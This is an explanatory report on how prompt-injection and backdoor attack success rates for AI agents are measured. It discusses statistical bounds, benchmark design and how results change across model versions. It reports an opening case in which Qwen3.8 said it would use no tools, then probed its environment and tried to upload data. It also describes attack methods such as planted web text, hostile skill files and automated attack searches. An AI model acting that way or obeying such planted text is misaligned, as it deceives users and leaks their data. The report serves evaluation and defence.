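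*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.8 was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then looked through a temporary folder, checked the machine's transfer tools and network settings, and tried to upload a short test string. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a fresh run of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule.

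Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file without being given any part of the command. To look for the cause, Cohere supplied the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. A small addition to that beginning raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs unprompted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch.

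Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) followed three days later. Check Point, which sells security products, and Cohere, which sells competing models to governments, both have a commercial interest in the subject. According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), a post on a threat-intelligence company's blog, Check Point replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times and got 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. No destination can have appeared more than 13 times, which counts against a simple backdoor that always sends data to one fixed address in this situation.

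The replays are much less informative about whether another kind of backdoor exists. Each began inside the upload command, as Check Point acknowledges, so they cannot show how often the model would start an upload, or why. A backdoor could also cause the model to start an upload but leave it to make up the address.

Many researchers favour a more ordinary explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments, and Сизов (2026) writes in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that a model could learn to save files to Alibaba's cloud if those environments often saved files there. Bot Mutiny reports that Cohere released its raw records, and that one initial sceptic who read them found strong evidence that the model invents suspicious addresses but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*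 that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October and had not answered questions from two news outlets.

The evidence for a backdoor would be stronger if researchers ran whole tasks with and without a specific signal and found that the signal made uploads much more common. They would also want to compare the model with a clean copy, as Kou and colleagues did in their controls, but no clean copy of this model is known to exist. If the behaviour occurs in one call in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 new calls for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

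Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model attempted an unsafe action, but doesn't prove that it has a backdoor. He advises against giving the model broad autonomy until someone has investigated further. In the meantime, users can restrict its network access, which protects them whether or not it has a backdoor.

### What zero successes can show

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate well above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, an attack with a 10% success rate has about a 12% chance of failing every trial in a 20-trial test.

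The usual 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% for errors on each side. Its upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.025:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For zero successes in 140 trials, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/140), or 2.6%. For zero in 20, it is 16.8%. The measured ASR is 0% in both tests, but the second result is compatible with an attack that works one time in six. Some papers give a one-sided bound, which uses 0.05 instead of 0.025 and is slightly lower (2.1% for 140 trials).

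Sampling error also limits comparisons between defences. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the best defence. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates were 0.4% to 12.1% and 0% to 8.2%, so the test did not show that the defence helped. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a drop in ASR from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition.

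A confidence interval accounts only for random variation. For the faulty 62.8% result on Llama 3.1 8B, a 95% interval would run from about 48% to 76%, which excludes the 0% found in the corrected test. More trials with the same faulty scoring would have narrowed the interval and made the wrong result look more certain.

### Repeated runs on the same tasks

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, but researchers often reach a large number of trials by running the same tasks several times. Suppose 140 trials consist of 20 tasks with seven runs each. If an agent always resists the attack on a particular task, the six extra runs add little information about how it would behave on a new task.

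A common approximation converts the total into an equivalent number of independent trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical).

| Correlation between runs | Effective trials | Upper bound for zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 4.1% |
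| 0.5 | 35 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 16.8% |

If no attack succeeds, the results don't vary, so r can't be estimated from them. The cautious choice is then to use the number of tasks as the sample size, which gives a bound of 16.8%. The smaller bound applies only to how often the attack works on those same 20 tasks.

Shaw's 258 attack runs are the same 43 attacks repeated under six combinations of model and defence. The 1.2% attack success rate comes from three successes, all on GPT-5.6 Terra, which appear to be one attack that worked under three of that model's four conditions. Counting them as three independent successes would overstate the evidence.

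Liu avoids the problem by averaging the sessions for each task before comparing controls. The reduction in successful attacks was then not statistically significant, because the result changed on only 3 of 24 tasks. Shahriyar and colleagues resample by drawing 64 tasks at random from the original 64, allowing repeats, and keeping all the runs of each task together. They recalculate the result for 2,000 such samples and use the spread of the results to get the confidence interval.

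Backdoor test results also vary with the victim model. Single-try success differed by almost 25 points among Hu and colleagues' three 4B models, even with the same kind of poison and the same ordinary-text trigger. Testing one of those models on thousands more prompts would measure that model precisely, but would not show how much the result depends on the training run.

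## What happens to the figures when models and attacks change

Developers replace their agents every few months and attackers change their methods, so a published rate can soon be out of date. The measurements that track commercial agents across versions concern prompt injection, so they don't give a backdoor rate for any new agent. But they do show how much a rate can change with the model, the attack text or the number of attempts, and backdoor rates depend on the same things.

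### What carries over to backdoors

A backdoor in the weights is specific to a particular copy of a model, so if a newer model resists hostile text better than its predecessor, that is evidence only about copies nobody has tampered with. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to ignore instructions from untrusted content, but a backdoor trigger need not contain any instruction.

Old backdoor results are also a poor guide to how newer models will behave. The 100% that Cheng and colleagues measured applies to the models in which they planted AgentGhost. To learn whether a newer model is easier to backdoor, researchers would have to plant the same backdoor in both models and compare each with its own clean copy. Hu and colleagues compared model sizes this way and found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with size, but they did not compare generations. If a developer makes a new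 version by training a backdoored model further, the backdoor may survive.

A backdoor in stored state is different because the poisoned files remain when the model is replaced. The useful test is therefore to run the new model with the old files. Among the prompt-injection results, those for hostile skill files come closest to that test.

### Browser attacks and skill files on the same models

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (June 2026) tested whether attacks from earlier papers still worked on newer agents. Saban wrote the attack text by hand from the papers' descriptions and planted it in mock websites, such as a bank, a shop and a staff portal. Saban reports no successful attacks in 140 runs of multi-step tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions on the page, so its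 resistance probably comes from training.

The same setup recorded successful attacks on older models. On single-action tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o obeyed 6% to 7% of the attacks, mostly messages that falsely said the task was complete. The zero therefore can't be explained by a scoring program that never registers an attack.

The result is still weaker evidence than it looks. Saban's counts imply that 4 of the 140 runs contained no attack. The rest were about 80 runs of Sonnet 4.6 and 56 of GPT-5.4. With so few runs, the result is compatible with true rates of up to 4.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6.4% for GPT-5.4. Ten of the GPT-5.4 runs used an email task that the model never completed, so they provide little evidence about its resistance.

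The total also leaves out a banking task in which each model stopped work one time after a banner displayed an instruction to stop. Saban dropped the task because the stored correct answer no longer matched the balance on the page. That mismatch affects the score for the user's task but not whether the agent followed the injected instruction, so there is a good case for counting both stops as successful attacks. The rate would then be 2 in 152, or 1.3%.

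In a separate test, Saban ran the same two models on pages from VPI-Bench, a visual prompt-injection benchmark. The models began the attacker's task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and in 5 of 20 runs with hostile emails or chat messages. These were attempts, and login pages stopped most of them from going further. So even in a browser, the zero applies only to Saban's own attack text.

Saban also tested the models as coding agents on SkillBench, a companion benchmark of hostile skill files. An AI judge decided whether the agent had achieved the attacker's aim, such as sending private files to an outside server.

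| Model | Strongest attack | All attacks tested on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88.0%) |

Only one attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. The other two, including the one that reached 79% on GPT-5.4, failed in all 80 runs. A test with only one of these attacks could have made either model look safer.

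Saban concludes that safety training has concentrated on browsers and left coding agents exposed. That may be part of the explanation, but coding in general does not seem to make agents more vulnerable. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the agent worked from the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

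The role of the text may matter more. A web page is usually material for a task, whereas a skill file exists to give the agent instructions, so an agent that has learned to distrust pages could still trust its skill files. SkillBench also uses different attacks and scoring from the browser test, so comparing the two cannot isolate the cause.

### Retired models and unpublished attack text

Saban also checked whether outsiders could reproduce the main results of six earlier papers. By Saban's count, four tested a model that is no longer available and did not release their attack text. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which two of the papers used, but Anthropic withdrew it first. Without the old model and the original text, nobody can tell whether a lower attack success rate on a new model reflects a safer model or a poorer imitation of the attack.

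The count of four is questionable because it appears to include the paper *RedTeamCUA*, yet Saban says elsewhere that both models were still available. *RedTeamCUA* also prints the pattern for its attack text.

Automatically optimised wording cannot fully explain the high published rates. Saban attributes them to automated searches, which find wording that people would not write, but the attack text in *RedTeamCUA* is handwritten and produced some of the highest rates.

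Saban tried a small automated search of the browser attacks, which cost about $10 in total. For each model, it made five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and attack, and none of the 50 succeeded. This is weak evidence of how the models would withstand a determined attacker, since a search with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time. Saban makes no claim about larger searches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a stronger attack search raised the rate for Claude Opus 5 on the same coding scenarios from 2.68% to 90.93%.

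### A low rate can come from a weak agent

An agent may try to follow hostile instructions but fail to carry them out. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) therefore recorded how often agents attempted an attack as well as how often they completed it. The agents control a desktop computer and visit copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. Text planted on those sites contains instructions to do harm on the desktop, such as deleting a file or sending one to the attacker.

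The main test has 864 cases, and in each one the agent starts on the page that contains the hostile text. A program checks whether the harm occurred, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent tried to cause it. An attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs. Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, normally asks the user to confirm risky actions.

| Agent | Attempt rate | ASR | ASR as a share of attempt rate |
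|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |
| Operator, checks stop the attack | 14.1% | 7.6% | 54% |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, the attempt rate fell by 10 points but the ASR rose by nearly 12. The newer model was misled less often but completed a larger share of the attacks it attempted, so ASR alone would make it seem easier to mislead.

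The gap can be much wider for a single kind of attack. When the attacker wanted a private file posted on the forum, GPT-4o attempted the task in 88.3% of cases and completed it in none. The 0% ASR reflects GPT-4o's lack of skill. A more capable agent that was just as easily misled could have an ASR close to 88%.

The same applies to a backdoor whose harmful action takes several steps, but much less to one that needs a single click.

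Liao and colleagues also ran 50 cases from start to finish, so that the agent had to find the page with the hostile text by itself. They later added newer Claude models to this test and examined why each attack succeeded or failed.

| Agent | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Tried and failed | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
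| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

(Sonnet 4.5 also stopped abruptly in ten cases, and its published counts leave three more unexplained.)

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same ASR for different reasons. When attacks on Sonnet 3.7 failed, it was usually because the model got lost or could not complete them, so greater ability alone would have made it more dangerous. Opus 4.6 reached the attack text every time, recognised half of the attacks and carried out the other half, so its ASR depends on how well it recognises them.

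### Why 1.29% and 50% do not conflict

Anthropic reported a much larger improvement over the same period. According to Saban, the attack success rate in its browser test fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. Liao and colleagues found a fall from 83% for Opus 4.5 to 50% for Opus 4.6. The newer models resisted more attacks in both cases, but the results come from different models and very different tests.

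Liao and colleagues chose their 50 cases because those attacks had worked best on earlier agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the page with the hostile text, its ASR was 42.9% across all 864 cases and 100% on these 50. The 50% for Opus 4.6 therefore comes from unusually difficult cases, and its rate on the full set would probably be lower.

The tasks differ as well. In *RedTeamCUA*, the user sends the agent to a website to find out how to do something, such as install a program, and the hostile text sits among the instructions the agent came for. In Saban's browser test, the user has already said what to do, and the hostile text interrupts that task. An attack should be easier to recognise in the second situation. But this can't fully explain Saban's result of zero, because Sonnet 4.6 also resisted when its prompt encouraged it to follow instructions on the page.

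Anthropic's 1.29% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts worked. Counting this way would normally produce a higher figure than counting a single attempt, so it does not explain the gap.

Opus 4.6 was also vulnerable in Anthropic's own tests when it worked from the screen. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of those tests without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For a company that wants an agent to install software from online instructions, these results and the 50% are more relevant than the 1.29%.

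Repeated attempts helped the attacker more in some scenarios than in others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time. The actual figure after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so the attack must have failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. A success rate for one attempt can't be converted into a rate for many without knowing how the successes were distributed across scenarios.

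### The same models measured in July and September

Anthropic has since published two overlapping sets of figures, which show how much a rate changes when the model stays the same. The July figures come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures from the card for Fable 5.1. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's extended reasoning ("thinking") on and the safeguards against prompt injection off. "Screen" means an agent that works through a graphical interface.

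| Model | Screen, July | Screen, September | Browser, July | Browser, September | Coding, July | Coding, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.18% | 3.70% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 0.07% | – | 2.64% | – | 9.26% |

The coding rate for Opus 5 rose almost fivefold between the two cards. This is probably because the September tests included a feature of Anthropic's products that passes requests flagged by a cybersecurity filter to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and none of those meant for Sonnet 5, whose rate hardly changed.

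In the Fable 5.1 test, the older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the coding requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure is a fair measure of what a customer would experience, but it mostly describes Opus 4.8. Anyone testing such a product for a backdoor would need to record which model answered each request, because the suspect model might answer very few of them.

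The browser rates fell for both older models, although neither had changed. Anthropic had replaced a set of 129 test environments with one of 110, which it built by finding attacks that worked on Opus 4.7. Without the repeated measurements, a reader might have thought the rates were lower because the models were safer, when the new test was easier.

A wrong setting also affected some of the July results. Gray Swan, the security company whose attack tool Anthropic used for the screen and coding tests, found that runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. For Opus 5 on screen tasks, Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.39% without thinking, and the corrected rate is 3.57%. Passing requests to an older model might explain some of the increase, but the wrong setting is the more likely cause because the rate with thinking fell over the same period.

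When few attacks succeed, the ranking of models can also depend on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In the September screen test, each model faced 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice, in two different scenarios, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer by attempts but less safe by scenarios, though there were too few successes for either ranking to be reliable.

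With safeguards on, the September rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.07% on screen tasks, 2.05% on coding tasks and 0% in the browser. The safeguards made no difference to the screen result, but they stopped most of the coding attacks that succeeded without them and all 29 such browser attacks. A single figure for "Claude with safeguards" would hide how much their effect varies between types of task.

Fixed benchmarks eventually stop being informative. Anthropic retired one Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and replaced it with another from Gray Swan that takes its attacks from public competitions. Between July and September, the new benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Opus 5 would succeed rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The chance for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%.

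Anthropic leaves out models that contestants attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. For the same reason, a new model can look more robust than it is when it is tested with attacks developed against its predecessor.

These figures are already one release behind. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that version's system card also has a section on prompt injection.

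### What a dated result has to state

A reader can compare an old result with a new one only if both come with the date of the test and the following details:

- **Model version:** the exact release, its thinking setting and any other model that may answer in its place. For a backdoor, this also means the particular tampered copy and the clean copy used for comparison.
- **Agent software:** the program that runs the model, and what it allows the agent to read and do. Sonnet 4.6 gave very different results as a browser agent and as a coding agent with skill files.
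- **Attack set:** the number of attacks and scenarios, how the researchers selected them and which models they used to develop them. If the text is too dangerous to publish, the researchers can say whether other testers may have access to it.
- **Attempts allowed:** the number of tries per scenario, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier ones.
- **Defence version:** which safeguards were on, their versions and settings, and the result without them.
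- **Scoring rule:** what counts as success, whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario, and which runs the researchers excluded.

Anthropic's September screen result for Fable 5.1 would then read roughly as follows. With thinking on and no safeguards against prompt injection, Gray Swan's attack tool succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on screen tasks across 14 scenarios. Opus 4.8 answered 10% of the requests, and one of the two successes was against it.
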